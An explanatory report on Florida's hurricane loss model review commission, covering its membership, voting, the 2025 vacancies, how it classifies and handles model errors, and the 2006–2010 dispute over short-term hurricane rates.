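After the closed session on a model, the twelve members of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology vote in public on whether to accept it. State law specifies the job or expertise each member must have. The table is based on the statute as the Florida Legislature restated it in 2026.

| Seat | Who fills it | The member serves until |
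|---|---|---|
| Insurance consumer advocate | Whoever holds the office | leaving the office |
| Head of operations at the Catastrophe Fund | Whoever holds the office | leaving the office |
| Executive director of Citizens, the state-created insurer, or an employee with actuarial experience | Whoever holds the office | leaving the office |
| Director of the Division of Emergency Management, or an employee | Whoever holds the office | leaving the office |
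| Actuary on the Catastrophe Fund's advisory council | State Board of Administration | leaving the council |
| Actuary who handles property rate filings at the Office of Insurance Regulation | Director of the Office | the director's term ends |
| Actuary at an insurer with at least 1% of the state's homeowners' premiums | Chief Financial Officer | the Chief Financial Officer's term ends |
| Professor of insurance finance with a background in actuarial science | Chief Financial Officer | same |
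| Professor of statistics with a background in insurance | Chief Financial Officer | same |
| Professor of computer system design | Chief Financial Officer | same |
| Professor of meteorology who specializes in hurricanes | Chief Financial Officer | same |
| Structural engineer who is a professor and an expert in wind protection | Governor | no term stated |

All five professors must work full time at state universities, so ten of the twelve members work for the state, a state university or Citizens. Modelers have no seat, but several members represent organizations with a stake in the results. If a new model raised loss costs by 20%, Citizens and the private insurer could ask for higher rates, the Office would have to rule on the requests, and the consumer advocate would represent policyholders.

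The Chief Financial Officer, an elected official, has the most influence over membership. The CFO fills five seats and heads the Department of Financial Services, where the consumer advocate, another commission member, works. The Legislature added the Governor's seat, which is for an engineer, in 2013, raising the membership from eleven to twelve.

### Who pays, and who picks the chair

The Commission has its offices within the State Board of Administration, whose three trustees are the Governor, the Attorney General and the Chief Financial Officer. The Board names the Commission's chair every year, fills the advisory council seat and approves the budget, though the Commission says the Board has no governing authority over it. In July 2023 the chair was the advisory council's actuary, so the Board had chosen the same person for both positions.

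The Catastrophe Fund pays for the Commission's travel, expenses and staff as part of its own running costs. The Commission's five staff members all work for the Fund. Commission members receive no salary.

Modelers therefore do not pay the people who judge them. But the Fund uses accepted models to set the premiums it charges insurers, and its head of operations votes on those models. It is not obvious whether the Fund would prefer higher or lower modeled losses. Higher losses would bring it more premium, but its trustees are elected officials who have reason to want cheap insurance. The trustees cannot overturn a vote, but they could refuse money for a study. The Commission must estimate the cost of any new project and propose it before January 1 for the Board's budget review.

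Nobody can sue commission members for carrying out their duties, so a modeler cannot threaten an unpaid professor with a lawsuit for voting against its model.

### Which conflicts of interest bar a vote

The Commission accepts that people with the expertise it needs will have general conflicts of interest. Only a "special" conflict prevents a member from voting. A special conflict exists when the member, a relative, a business associate or someone who has hired the member stands to gain or lose money directly from the decision. A gain that is speculative, uncertain or dependent on many other events does not count. A member with a special conflict must declare it and stay out of all Commission work in that area.

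A professor who consulted for a modeler would clearly have a special conflict when that modeler's product came up for a vote. The insurer's actuary is a harder case. An employer that uses the model under review might benefit from its acceptance, but only if the employer files for new rates, the Office approves them and customers stay. The Commission would probably call that benefit uncertain and let the actuary vote.

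In January 2025 the Commission's meteorologist was a professor at Florida International University, which submits the state's public model. A professor's pay does not normally depend on whether a colleague's model passes, so this would probably count as a general conflict too. Many people would still doubt the meteorologist's independence.

Members in academic seats can also do outside work. *Governor Ron DeSantis Appoints Omar “Sean” Martin to the Florida Commission* (Florida Governor's Office, 2022) describes the new engineer as a professor who also consulted for an engineering firm. That consulting has no evident link to a hurricane model.

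Florida law requires officials, including commission members, to vote when they attend unless they have a special conflict. The director of emergency management therefore votes on goodness-of-fit tests, and the meteorologist votes on how a model treats deductibles.

### How the vote works

The Commission needs seven members for a quorum, and they can attend by phone or video. The chair reads the title of each standard, the modeler explains how the model meets it, and the Professional Team comments before members ask questions. After each group of standards, the Commission takes a roll-call vote. A court reporter records the proceedings.

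The Commission votes on the standards in six groups, so a model can pass all 38 in six votes. Any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. For example, a member who shared the doubts about Verisk's winds could have asked for one on Standard M-2 instead of voting on all the meteorological standards together. The Commission can also vote that a standard does not apply to a model.

Each vote needs a majority of the members present, which is seven if all twelve attend and four if only seven do. A model must win every vote, so failing even one of the 38 standards makes it unacceptable, however well it does on the rest. The majority can be different members each time. With seven members present, a model could pass all six groups of standards even if three members voted against it on the meteorological standards and a different three on the statistical ones.

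### Appeals and the acceptance letter

A modeler whose model fails has 30 days to appeal to the Commission itself. The Commission first hears the modeler's reasons and votes on whether to reconsider. If it agrees, it can ask for more data, and the modeler can present any trade secrets in another closed session. The Commission then votes separately on each standard it has reopened.

The Commission decides an appeal based on information that the modeler had not supplied before. It can also reopen standards that the model had already passed if the new information casts doubt on them.

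The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2023) sends successful modelers a letter with standard wording, which it also used in letters to Moody's from July 2023 confirming updates to the company's accepted model. In each letter, the commission identifies the versions of the model and the software that runs it, declares the model "acceptable for projecting hurricane loss costs and hurricane probable maximum loss levels" in Florida's residential rate filings, and gives the date the acceptance expires.

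The Commission's acceptance letter covers one version of a model, for one state and one use, and does not grade or rank accepted models. An insurer could not cite it as approval for using the same model to decide how much reinsurance to buy or to set premiums for houses in Georgia. Only the chair or acting chair signs letters about updates, after consulting two members of the Professional Team, so the full Commission votes on the original model but not on every later version.

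### Five empty seats

Every seat on the Commission was filled on January 30, 2025 (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, *Commission Members*, 2025). By May 22, all five seats that the Chief Financial Officer fills were vacant (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025), and they were still vacant when the Commission published its standards on November 1. The Commission had lost its experts in statistics, meteorology, computer design and insurance finance, along with the private insurer's actuary. The seven remaining members were just enough for a quorum.

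By June 2025, the Commission had five members "deemed ineligible to serve" because Florida's Chief Financial Officer had left office, a change unrelated to hurricane models. Jimmy Patronis still held the office in February, according to the Florida Department of Financial Services (2025), but it had been vacant for several months by June, as The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported. Under the statute, an appointee's service ends when the term of the Chief Financial Officer who made the appointment ends. The statute does not let appointees stay on until a successor arrives, and it sets no deadline for filling the seats.

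The vacancies came in the middle of the review of models under the 2023 standards and left the commission without its chair, the statistician, and its vice chair, the insurer's actuary. The commission's *Agenda* (2025) for June 11–13 therefore began with the election of a presiding chair, followed by the review of Karen Clark & Company's model. Sean Martin, the engineer, was acting chair by the end of June and still had that title in November.

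The Commission had seven members, so one absence would have left it without the quorum it needed to vote. A member who abstained because of a special conflict would still have counted toward the quorum. Four votes were enough to pass a group of standards, and five of the seven members came from state agencies or Citizens. The members included two actuaries and an engineer, but the seats reserved for a statistician, a meteorologist and a computer scientist were vacant.

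The Professional Team has experts in all three fields, and their advice helps the members when those experts agree. But when their dispute over Verisk's winds reached the Commission in June, the meteorology seat was empty. The members could question Verisk and hear the team's comments, but none of them held a seat that required expertise in hurricanes. The Commission presumably also lacked experts in these fields when it adopted the 2025 standards in October, including the new ones on AI, since its member lists from September and November show the same vacancies.

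An earlier Commission instead canceled its meeting of January 21, 2011, because the newly elected Chief Financial Officer, Jeff Atwater, had not yet filled the same five seats, according to *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Canceled* (2011), a notice from the law firm Colodny Fass. Six of the eleven members at the time remained, also a bare majority.

Waiting for new members would have been much more disruptive in 2025, because it would have left insurers with no currently accepted hurricane model for months. Insurers could rely on the models accepted under the 2021 standards only until about March 2026. On August 25, 2026, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) still listed all five seats as vacant, although Blaise Ingoglia had been Chief Financial Officer since at least November 2025.

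The problem is likely to return even if Ingoglia fills the seats soon. Florida elects its Chief Financial Officer every four years, and the next term starts in January 2027, the same month the Commission is due to review submissions under the 2025 standards. Anyone he appointed before then would soon need a new appointment. The Legislature could avoid this by letting members serve until their successors take over, or by giving them staggered fixed terms.

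### Has the industry captured the review?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Weinkle (2020), in *Experts, regulatory capture, and the “governor's dilemma”*, applied this idea broadly to hurricane risk science. Using the field's history and several short case studies, she argued that the insurance industry directs, funds and validates much of the research behind estimates of hurricane risk. Scientists who appear to be outside the industry often have close ties to it. On her account, this gives priority to the industry's view of hurricane risk and can reduce the debate about disaster losses to how to price insurance.

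The law allows the Commission to consider any actuarial method that might improve loss projections, but it has reviewed only computer models because, in its view, no other approach is widely accepted. Modelers and insurers can take part in the committee meetings that draft the standards, where the Commission hopes for consensus among those present. Anyone can propose a change, but the proposal must state the problem, include exact replacement wording, and arrive at least ten business days before the meeting. The chair must reject topics outside the Commission's scope. A modeler with a compliance department can meet these conditions easily, but a homeowner who thinks premiums are too high probably cannot.

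There is also evidence that the Commission acts independently of the modelers. At its meeting on September 20 and 21, 2007, it rejected nearly all the changes to the standards that private modelers had suggested, including several alternative wordings for the meteorological standards, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). It also turned down proposals for paperless submissions and for letting a company submit more than one model, but said it would consider both the following year.

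The 2007 meeting shows that the Commission could refuse modelers, which a fully captured body would rarely do. But this was only one meeting, and the law firm's summary doesn't explain why the proposals failed. Modelers may also have won changes earlier, in committee, where the Commission now settles most questions before the formal vote. Rejecting a modeler's wording also doesn't answer Weinkle's broader point, because a panel can be strict about how companies model hurricanes without asking whether insurance prices deserve so much of the attention.

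Florida's industry is also less united than the capture argument implies. Modelers compete with each other to sell to insurers. An insurer that thinks a model exaggerates its losses may want a stricter review, because inflated estimates could raise what it pays for reinsurance. The Office and the consumer advocate also have seats, and their job is to question high rates. The danger that modelers will directly influence the vote therefore seems smaller than the danger of a shared outlook among experts who have spent their careers in the same small field.

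Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not easily solve that problem. Weinkle describes a "governor's dilemma" in which regulators lose control over how society understands the risk if they leave the research to industry, but may hold back the knowledge they need if they take more control. The same trade-off appears in the Commission's membership rules, which require the statistician to have a background in insurance and the professor of insurance finance to have one in actuarial science. Banning everyone with ties to the industry could exclude the people best able to find a mistake in a loss estimate.

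## What happens when an accepted model changes or contains an error?

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepts one version of a model at a time, but modelers keep working on their programs after the vote. Sometimes they find mistakes in versions that insurers are already using.

An acceptance also depends on the platform and the settings. In a letter to Impact Forecasting, Yager (2021), the Commission's chair at the time, accepted Florida Hurricane Model Version 1.0 on ELEMENTS Version 15.0. ELEMENTS is the platform, the software an insurer uses to enter its data and run the model. Yager also limited the acceptance to the options shown on the company's input form and output report. An insurer that ran the same version with other settings would be using a model the Commission had not accepted. Under the Commission's 2025 report, the head of the Office of Insurance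 Regulation gets a copy of each letter, so the Office can compare a rate filing with the exact version and platform accepted.

Every acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on November 1, 2029, whatever the date of the vote. A model accepted in June 2027 would stay accepted for about two years and five months, after which the statute gives insurers another 120 days. If the Commission keeps to its usual cycle, it will vote on models under the 2027 standards in mid-2029, a few months before the older acceptances expire.

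### The duty to report a difference

A modeler that discovers any difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use must promptly notify the Commission in writing. The Commission counts any departure from the exact model it accepted as a difference, including a fault that changes no results. Updates that follow the separate procedures described below do not count.

The modeler must explain when and how it found the difference, what caused it, how it has revised the model and how it will prevent a repeat. It also completes five forms twice, once with the accepted version and once with the corrected one. They cover loss costs by ZIP Code, the range of loss costs, probable maximum losses, the effect of protective features and the statewide average loss. The modeler calculates the percentage changes from unrounded figures and assigns the difference to one of three classes:

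| Class | Loss costs by ZIP Code | Probable maximum losses | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No change anywhere | No change for any return period | The modeler documents the difference and the acceptance continues |
| Type II | At least one changes, but none by more than 1% | May change, but not in the third significant digit after rounding | The modeler has 14 days to revise the model, and the Commission votes on the revision |
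| Type III | At least one changes by more than 1% | Or at least one changes in the third significant digit | The Commission suspends the model at once, and the modeler has 60 days to revise it |

Suppose a model gives one ZIP Code a loss cost of 4.00, and correcting an error raises it to 4.03. The change is 0.75%, so the difference is Type II. If the corrected figure were 4.06, the change would be 1.5% and the difference would be Type III, which could lead to the model's suspension across the state even if no other ZIP Code's loss cost changed. For a house insured for $300,000, the expected yearly loss would rise from $1,200 to $1,209 in the first case and to $1,218 in the second.

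The test for probable maximum losses is less consistent because it depends on rounding. If a correction raised the 1-in-100-year loss from $48.26 billion to $48.34 billion, both figures would round to $48.3 billion and the difference would be Type II. A correction from $48.34 billion to $48.36 billion is only a quarter as large, but the second figure rounds to $48.4 billion, so a literal reading of the rule would make the difference Type III.

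These limits are much tighter than the uncertainty in the models. Standard S-4 allows a standard error of up to 2.5% of a county's loss cost, so a modeler could exceed the 1% limit by replacing its simulated storms with a new random set. The limits make more sense as a check that insurers are using the model the reviewers examined. A model could represent hurricanes badly and still stay within the limits, as long as every client had the version the Commission accepted.

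### Small differences

The modeler proposes the class, and the Commission's chair checks it with at least three members of the Professional Team. On April 4, 2023, Impact Forecasting reported a Type I error in the model that Yager had accepted in 2021. Nine days later, Yager asked for more regression tests, which compare a program's results before and after a change. The company supplied them on June 13. On June 19, Yager confirmed that the correction did not change any ZIP Code's loss cost or any probable maximum loss, and that the model remained acceptable until its original expiry date. Insurers could use the model throughout the review.

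Some reports concern more trivial errors. Applied Research Associates told the Commission in *Notification of Error in Figure 23(b) of ARA's Submission* (2019) that it had assembled the data for one graph incorrectly. The model was unchanged, and the company classed the mistake as Type I. Under the 2025 rules, it would probably count as an editorial error in the submission, which the modeler corrects by filing a list of errata.

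The Commission can suspend a model over a Type I difference only if the modeler fails to document it satisfactorily. The penalty is heavier if the modeler misses the deadline on a Type II difference, because the model then stays suspended until the Commission has voted on a revised model. A revised model gets a new version number but keeps the old expiry date.

On March 7, 2013, the Commission had to decide how to treat a corrected model, with no written instructions on whether to vote on the standards again. Risk Management Solutions (RMS) had reported an error in an accepted version of its RiskLink model in October 2012 and told its clients through its website in November. The error changed loss costs by well under 1%, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Corrected RMS Model* (2013). Members were unsure whether the corrected program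 was a new model or a repaired version of the old one. An RMS representative argued that it was only an error correction. The members rescinded the old version, voted on the standards again and accepted the corrected version unanimously. They also agreed to discuss a procedure for the next edition of their report.

That vote came five months after the company's report. Under the 2025 rules the error would probably be Type II, which gives the modeler 14 days to revise the model, though the date of the vote still depends on when the Commission meets. The Commission now also follows its basic acceptance process for a revised model, which settles the question that troubled members in 2013.

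### The suspension of HurLoss 10.0

The Commission suspends a model with a Type III difference before investigating the difference. Colodny Fass reported one early suspension, on October 26, 2010, when the Commission called an emergency meeting over a software error in AIR Worldwide's model. The Commission's letters about Applied Research Associates' HurLoss model document a later case from acceptance to replacement.

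The Professional Team audited HurLoss 10.0 remotely on March 8–11, 2021, according to the Commission's report on the audit. The Commission accepted the model under its 2019 standards on June 1, and insurers could then use it in rate filings. More than six months later, on December 21, the modeling company wrote to the Commission to report an error, which the company classified as Type III.

Yager (2021) replied on December 27 that the acceptance was suspended immediately. The suspension would last until the Commission had completed an investigation and reviewed the corrected model against the 2019 standards, which the original had passed. The Commission accepted version 10.1 on February 3, 2022, 44 days after the company's letter and 38 days after the suspension. The new version replaced the old one and kept its expiry date of November 1, 2023.

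The Commission's letters don't give the cause or size of the error. A policyholder could infer from them only that at least one loss cost or probable maximum loss had been wrong by more than the Type II limits. The company had to give the cause in its notification and in an addendum to its submission.

The four-day audit had missed the error, and an earlier review had also missed a fault in HurLoss. On January 17, 2015, two days before the Professional Team was due to audit version 7.0, Applied Research Associates found a mistake in the windfield code. According to the Commission's report on that audit, the code mishandled the difference between wind speeds over land and over water. Such a mistake can affect loss estimates across the state. Version 6.0.a, which the Commission had already accepted, contained the same mistake. The company told the team that it would report a Type III difference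 in that version.

The mistake also disrupted the audit of the new version. The company had to rerun most of its meteorological and actuarial forms. It had also failed to update a 1935 hurricane in its historical record. The team left 17 standards unverified in January, most of them because they depended on the revised forms. The team returned on April 13 and verified all 17.

In both cases the modeler found the error and reported it. The rules depend heavily on modelers reporting their own errors, although the Commission must also suspend a model if its own reviewers discover a Type III difference. Modelers have a reason not to report a Type III error, because they lose their acceptance at once if they do and can go on supplying insurers if they don't.

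A modeler that hid an error would find it hard to correct quietly, because its next submission has to explain every change. To hide the correction, it would have to give a false reason for the change, and the experts who sign the submission would be certifying that reason. This requirement gives little protection against an error that the modeler never finds or decides not to correct.

The rules are less clear about how suspension affects insurers. The statute's 120-day grace period applies when an acceptance expires, with no mention of suspension. An insurer preparing a filing with HurLoss in January 2022 would presumably have had to wait or switch to another accepted model. The Office would have decided on any correction to rates already in force.

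If a modeler doesn't fix a Type III difference within 60 days, the Commission withdraws its acceptance. The modeler can appeal, but if it loses, it must wait the usual period before applying again.

### Planned updates

Modelers often sell a hurricane model in a package with models of other regions and hazards. A company that improves its earthquake model may therefore have to release a new version of the whole package, even though nothing has changed for Florida hurricanes. The Commission has a simpler procedure for interim updates that don't change Florida's results, because treating each release as an error would waste effort.

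The modeler describes the update and its tests, and a senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist certify that the results match those of the accepted model. They must have generated the main loss forms for this comparison, but the modeler sends the forms only if the chair asks for them. The chair consults at least three members of the Professional Team about a change to the model, and at least two about a change only to the platform. The modeler can treat a new platform as accepted for up to 60 days while it waits for a reply. AIR Worldwide asked for approval of its Touchstone 2022 platform on July 11, 2022, and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2022) replied two days later.

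Updating a model's ZIP Code data can change its results, as happened with Verisk's model. The modeler must explain any change of more than 1% in a ZIP Code's loss cost, but the Commission sets no upper limit on these changes. The chair can approve the update without a vote if the changes follow logically from the new data. A 1.5% change may be acceptable if it comes from a declared data update, even though the same change would lead to suspension if it came from a coding mistake. If the Commission rejects the update, the modeler cannot appeal, but the accepted version remains valid.

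A similar procedure applies when a modeler changes its hurricane or flood model and asks to change the other to match. The chair can approve the request if it causes only "minor differences" in the results, but significant differences go to the full Commission. The rules do not put a number on either term, so the chair has more discretion here than with errors.

### One model on two platforms

Some modelers offer the same model on more than one platform. The Commission can accept these versions together if the modeler submits them at the same time and shows that they are functionally equivalent. Their loss costs must match when rounded to three decimal places, and their probable maximum losses may differ by no more than 0.5%. The modeler must also show that any remaining differences come solely from the platforms or some other technological constraint.

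For example, loss costs of 4.0001 on one platform and 4.0004 on another both round to 4.000 and pass. If the second were 4.0006, it would round to 4.001 and the platforms would fail. This test is far stricter than the 1% limit for a Type II difference, probably because insurers could otherwise choose the platform that gave them the more convenient rate.

The tolerance for probable maximum losses is looser. Two platforms could produce figures of $48.26 billion and $48.50 billion and still count as equivalent, because the figures differ by just under 0.5%. If a modeler corrected an error on a single platform and the figure changed by the same amount, the Commission would have to suspend the model.

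## How did the Commission deal with short-term hurricane forecasts?

Modelers and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology disagreed about which years a storm rate should describe. Until 2006, modelers based their rates on averages over about a century of storms. The 2004 and 2005 seasons then cost insurers more than $80 billion. In response, the three main modelers each released a second set of rates that covered only the five years from 2006 to 2010. The three were Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now part of Moody's), AIR Worldwide (now Verisk) and EQECAT (now Cotality).

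RMS argued that warmer water in the tropical Atlantic had produced more and stronger hurricanes since 1995 and that this would continue for at least five more years. A long-term average mixes such active periods with quiet ones, so it would understate the near-term risk.

### How modelers made the five-year rates

Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later Karen Clark & Company, compared the three sets of rates in an article for Risk Management (2009). Claims Journal's *Fla. Recertifies Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2007) also reports EQECAT's method, and Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011) gives the later RMS figure.

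| Modeler | Basis of the five-year rates | Rise in average yearly U.S. losses, 2006 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | A statistical link between sea temperature and hurricane risk, applied to a five-year temperature forecast | 40% | 16% from 2007, after AIR dropped the temperature forecast |
| EQECAT | Historical storms from warm phases of the Atlantic only | 35–37% | Little change |
| RMS | Expert judgment | 40% | 25% from 2009 |

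RMS's method caused the most controversy. St. John (2010) reported in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, that RMS met four scientists in a Bermuda hotel room in October 2005. RMS asked them how many hurricanes would form from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach land, how many would hit the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. Their estimates differed, but all were above the historical average. RMS averaged them, which raised the estimated rate of major hurricanes (category 3 or higher) striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

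One of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, wanted to discuss where the storms would go. His research suggested that activity would shift north toward the Carolinas, but he said the facilitator told him there was no time. "We were just winging it," Elsner told St. John. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

RMS disputed this account. In a 2006 announcement, reproduced in Digital Insurance's *New RMS View of U.S. Hurricane Activity Rates Increases Losses by 40%*, the company said the experts had agreed unanimously that landfalls would be more likely than the long-term average implied. That is consistent with four different estimates that were all above average. RMS later replied that it had consulted 17 experts in all and had no commercial reason to overstate the risk, according to Colodny Fass' *Risk modellers take flak*. An RMS spokeswoman told The Royal Gazette that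 she understood Elsner felt the newspaper had exaggerated his concerns. Another of the four, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again.

In October 2008, RMS tried a more structured method. It gave seven experts 30 chips each to distribute among 39 climate models, then averaged the models according to the experts' choices. The forecast rate of major landfalls fell by about a ninth, from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, although St. John wrote that the risk had dropped by a third. The part of the rate above the long-term average fell by more than a third.

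Roger Pielke, one of the seven, later ranked the 39 models with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. This suggests that the forecast depended mostly on which models RMS had listed and much less on the experts' opinions of them. Pielke thought the list was biased upward.

### The effect on Florida loss estimates

RMS said its new rates raised average yearly losses in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast by 40% compared with the 1900–2005 average. The increase was closer to 50% compared with the average insurers had used before 2004.

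In the three-storm example from the first section, making every storm 40% more likely would raise the loss cost from $7 to $9.80 and the expected hurricane loss on a $300,000 house from $2,100 to $2,940 a year. With every other cost unchanged, the premium would rise from $6,000 to $7,120.

### Why RMS withdrew its model

RMS was the first company to submit a short-term model to the Commission, but withdrew it in May 2007 after the Professional Team could not verify that it met several standards. Claims Journal (2007) reported that Howard Eagelfeld, the Commission member from the Office of Insurance Regulation, said the team had doubts about how RMS had chosen its meteorologists and about some of the questions it had asked them. The team also could not verify that RMS's way of collecting their opinions was an acceptable technique. Eagelfeld added that the Commission had no absolute rule against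 a five-year model but required scientifically sound practices. According to St. John, the team's draft report also found that the change failed tests of credibility and bias.

Mitch Sattler, an RMS vice president, said the problem was the standards on using long-term landfall data since 1900. His description fits two of the 2006 standards. M-1 required modelers to base storm frequency on the official record since 1900, and M-4 (now M-3) required the probabilities of simulated storms to reflect that record.

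RMS could have asked for a second visit or argued its case before the Commission. Instead it resubmitted the model with long-term rates, and the Commission accepted that version in June. The Commission never voted on the five-year version, although PropertyCasualty360 (2007) described it as "rejected in May".

The Commission revised its wording that September. Its *Report of Activities* (2007) required modelers to validate their storm frequencies against the record since 1900, whereas the previous edition had required them to base frequencies on it. Modelers could apply trends, give some years more weight or use only part of the record, if accepted science and statistical methods justified it. A modeler that used only warm years also had to compare its results with the remaining years and with the complete record. The new wording seems slightly more open to short-term rates than the old,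 but no short-term model had passed by November 2010.

### Allstate uses the rates anyway

Before a 2008 law made accepted models compulsory, an insurer could use a method the Commission had refused to accept, and the Office could approve the resulting rates. According to St. John, Allstate raised the loss estimates of its long-term model by 41% in one filing and called this a "climate cycle" adjustment. Colodny Fass' *Allstate defends rates, says they were too low* reports that company executives told state senators they had used the unapproved short-term model in 2006 and 2007 and did not believe the law forbade it.

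The Office objected to short-term adjustments at a public hearing in November 2007. Its officials were particularly concerned that the Commission had not approved them, according to Colodny Fass' *Recap* (2007). A representative of the insurance consumer advocate complained that insurers used the adjustments only to raise rates. The next day the Office moved to refuse five filings from the Allstate companies, which had asked for average increases of 27% to 43%, though its stated reason was that the companies had not passed on the savings from cheaper reinsurance that the Catastrophe Fund had begun to offer that year.

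In January 2008 the insurance commissioner suspended Allstate's authority to do business in Florida, in an order aimed at its auto insurance. The company had not complied with subpoenas about its dealings with modelers, rating agencies and trade associations, according to Colodny Fass' *Allstate Suspended in Florida* (2008). The law passed later that year banned adjustments like Allstate's.

### The workshop of January 2009

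The Commission held a public workshop on short-term models on January 29 and 30, 2009. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Workshop Report* (2009) summarizes the discussion. Hugh Willoughby, the Commission's meteorologist, said that warmer seas had produced larger and more damaging storms, but that global warming trends did not indicate more landfalls. Wind shear and El Niño also affect how many storms reach the coast. Participants questioned his conclusion about global warming.

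Shree Khare of RMS said the company now combined about 20 models with expert opinion. Commission members asked for more scientific data and worried that the set of models was too complex to evaluate fairly. AIR acknowledged that models conditioned on the climate were more uncertain than traditional ones, but called its own reasonable, transparent and reproducible. It also objected to critics treating all modelers alike. Glen Daraskevich of Karen Clark & Company said that any judgment of a short-term model should consider its skill over the forecast period.

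Willoughby thought five years was too short a horizon. Other participants replied that the five-year model used the best available science. The chair, Randy Dumm, wanted more detail on how RMS collected expert opinions and more evidence for the models.

### How the rates reached homeowners through reinsurance

The Commission has no control over the models that reinsurers use to set their prices. By January 2006, four months before RMS released its new model, at least half a dozen reinsurers were using the model's numbers to price contracts. RMS was also the dominant modeler for Bermuda reinsurers, Florida's most important private source of hurricane cover.

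In December 2005 the rating agency A. M. Best said it would test whether insurers could survive two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in a row, with losses calculated by the five-year model. According to St. John, this meant the industry needed another $82 billion. An insurer that wanted to keep its rating had to find more capital or buy more reinsurance, whatever model it used in its Florida filings. Allstate told the 2007 hearing that the requirement was driving up its costs.

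Reinsurance is part of K, the cost of capital, in the premium formula from the first section. Suppose the insurer uses an accepted long-term model, so its expected hurricane loss stays at $2,100, but reinsurers raise their prices and K goes from $1,500 to $2,100. The premium rises from $6,000 to $6,800, even though the insurer's loss estimate includes no short-term rate. St. John (2010), in *Property insurers sending billions overseas*, put the share of Florida property premiums going to reinsurers at two thirds, so the effect could be larger than in this example.

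The Office could still refuse reinsurance costs that it considered excessive. St. John reported that State Farm had added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses and therefore bought more reinsurance from its parent company. She wrote that this led to a 47% rate increase, but State Farm only requested that increase. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the Office refused it in August 2008 because State Farm had not shown that its reinsurance costs were not excessive. An administrative law judge upheld the refusal that December.

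The Catastrophe Fund gave homeowners some protection because its premiums must follow accepted models as far as feasible. Insurers that needed more cover than the Fund offered still had to buy it at market prices.

### What happened from 2006 to 2010

Clark compared the forecasts with the first three seasons:

| 2006–2008 | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
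| Atlantic hurricanes | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| U.S. landfalls | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured U.S. losses, $ billion | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |

The forecasts in the table are Clark's approximations. The modelers had not published storm counts, so she applied each company's percentage increase in losses to the long-term averages. This probably overstates the forecast landfalls, since some of the forecast increase in losses came from stronger storms. Clark also had a stake in the result, because while running AIR she had urged A. M. Best not to rely on the five-year model. The actual figures are harder to dispute. Slightly more hurricanes than average formed in the Atlantic, as the modelers had expected, but fewer than average reached land.

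No hurricane struck the United States in 2009 or 2010. According to St. John, RMS had forecast at least 11 landfalls over the five years, most of them in Florida. Four occurred, none in Florida. Karen Clark & Company reported that the near-term models had severely overestimated losses over the full period, according to Artemis.

RMS replied, correctly, that one five-year lull did not disprove its forecast, but the lull is evidence against the forecast. If landfalls are independent of one another, the chance of four or fewer in five years is about 7% under the long-term average of 1.7 a year and about 1.5% under a forecast of 11 over the five years. Both figures were too high for these seasons, but the short-term forecast was further off.

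### Was the Commission right to hold out?

The case for the Commission rests mainly on what its reviewers knew in 2007, when nobody could be sure that the next few seasons would be quiet. They objected to a rate based on four people's opinions, collected by a method the reviewers could not verify, and some of the scientists involved later expressed similar doubts. The standards let the team reject the model without settling the scientific dispute over sea temperatures.

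Fixed standards also stop insurers from choosing whichever period suits them. When RMS lowered its forecast in 2009, many underwriters ignored the change, according to a broker St. John interviewed. They had quickly adopted the short-term rates when those rates raised loss estimates.

Critics argued that the Commission forced insurers to base prices for future hurricane risk on past storms. RMS called the historical average simplistic because it does not separate active periods from quiet ones. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, thought the state was suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. That motive is hard to reconcile with the state's public model, which Sattler himself said gave higher losses than any other. The Commission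 accepted that model under the 2006 standards, although the model's results may have changed by then.

The point about history is stronger. If Florida's hurricanes became twice as frequent, five years at the new rate would raise the average of a 125-year record by only about 4%. A homeowner who stays for fifty years might pay too little in active decades and too much in quiet ones, and come out roughly even, but an insurer that charges too little could fail in the first active decade. The Commission was probably right about the 2007 model, but a well-tested forecast would justify a different decision.

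### What the 2025 standards require

The Commission's 2025 standards leave some room for short-term forecasts. Standard M-1 lets a modeler adjust for climate, and M-3 lets it depart from its historical landfall rates, if it can justify the change. The Commission has accepted a Karen Clark & Company model with a climate adjustment, but that adjustment describes present conditions and does not predict the next five seasons.

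A five-year model would probably be easier to audit today than in 2007. According to a presentation by Risk Management Solutions (2018), the company had replaced its expert panels with a weighted average of 13 statistical models. The weights depend on how well each model reproduces past hurricane activity, and reviewers can check that. RMS still used the five-year rates as its reference view of Atlantic hurricane risk, so a reinsurer relying on that view could price Florida storms with rates that a Florida insurer could not use in a filing.

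## Does acceptance show that a model is accurate?

Insurers may rely on a model only after the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology finds it "accurate or reliable." Florida law defines neither word, so the Commission wrote its own definitions. Its 2025 report defines an accurate model as one that meets the Commission's standards, which are meant to ensure scientifically acceptable loss projections. A reliable model gives statistically similar results each time someone uses it, without inherent or known bias.

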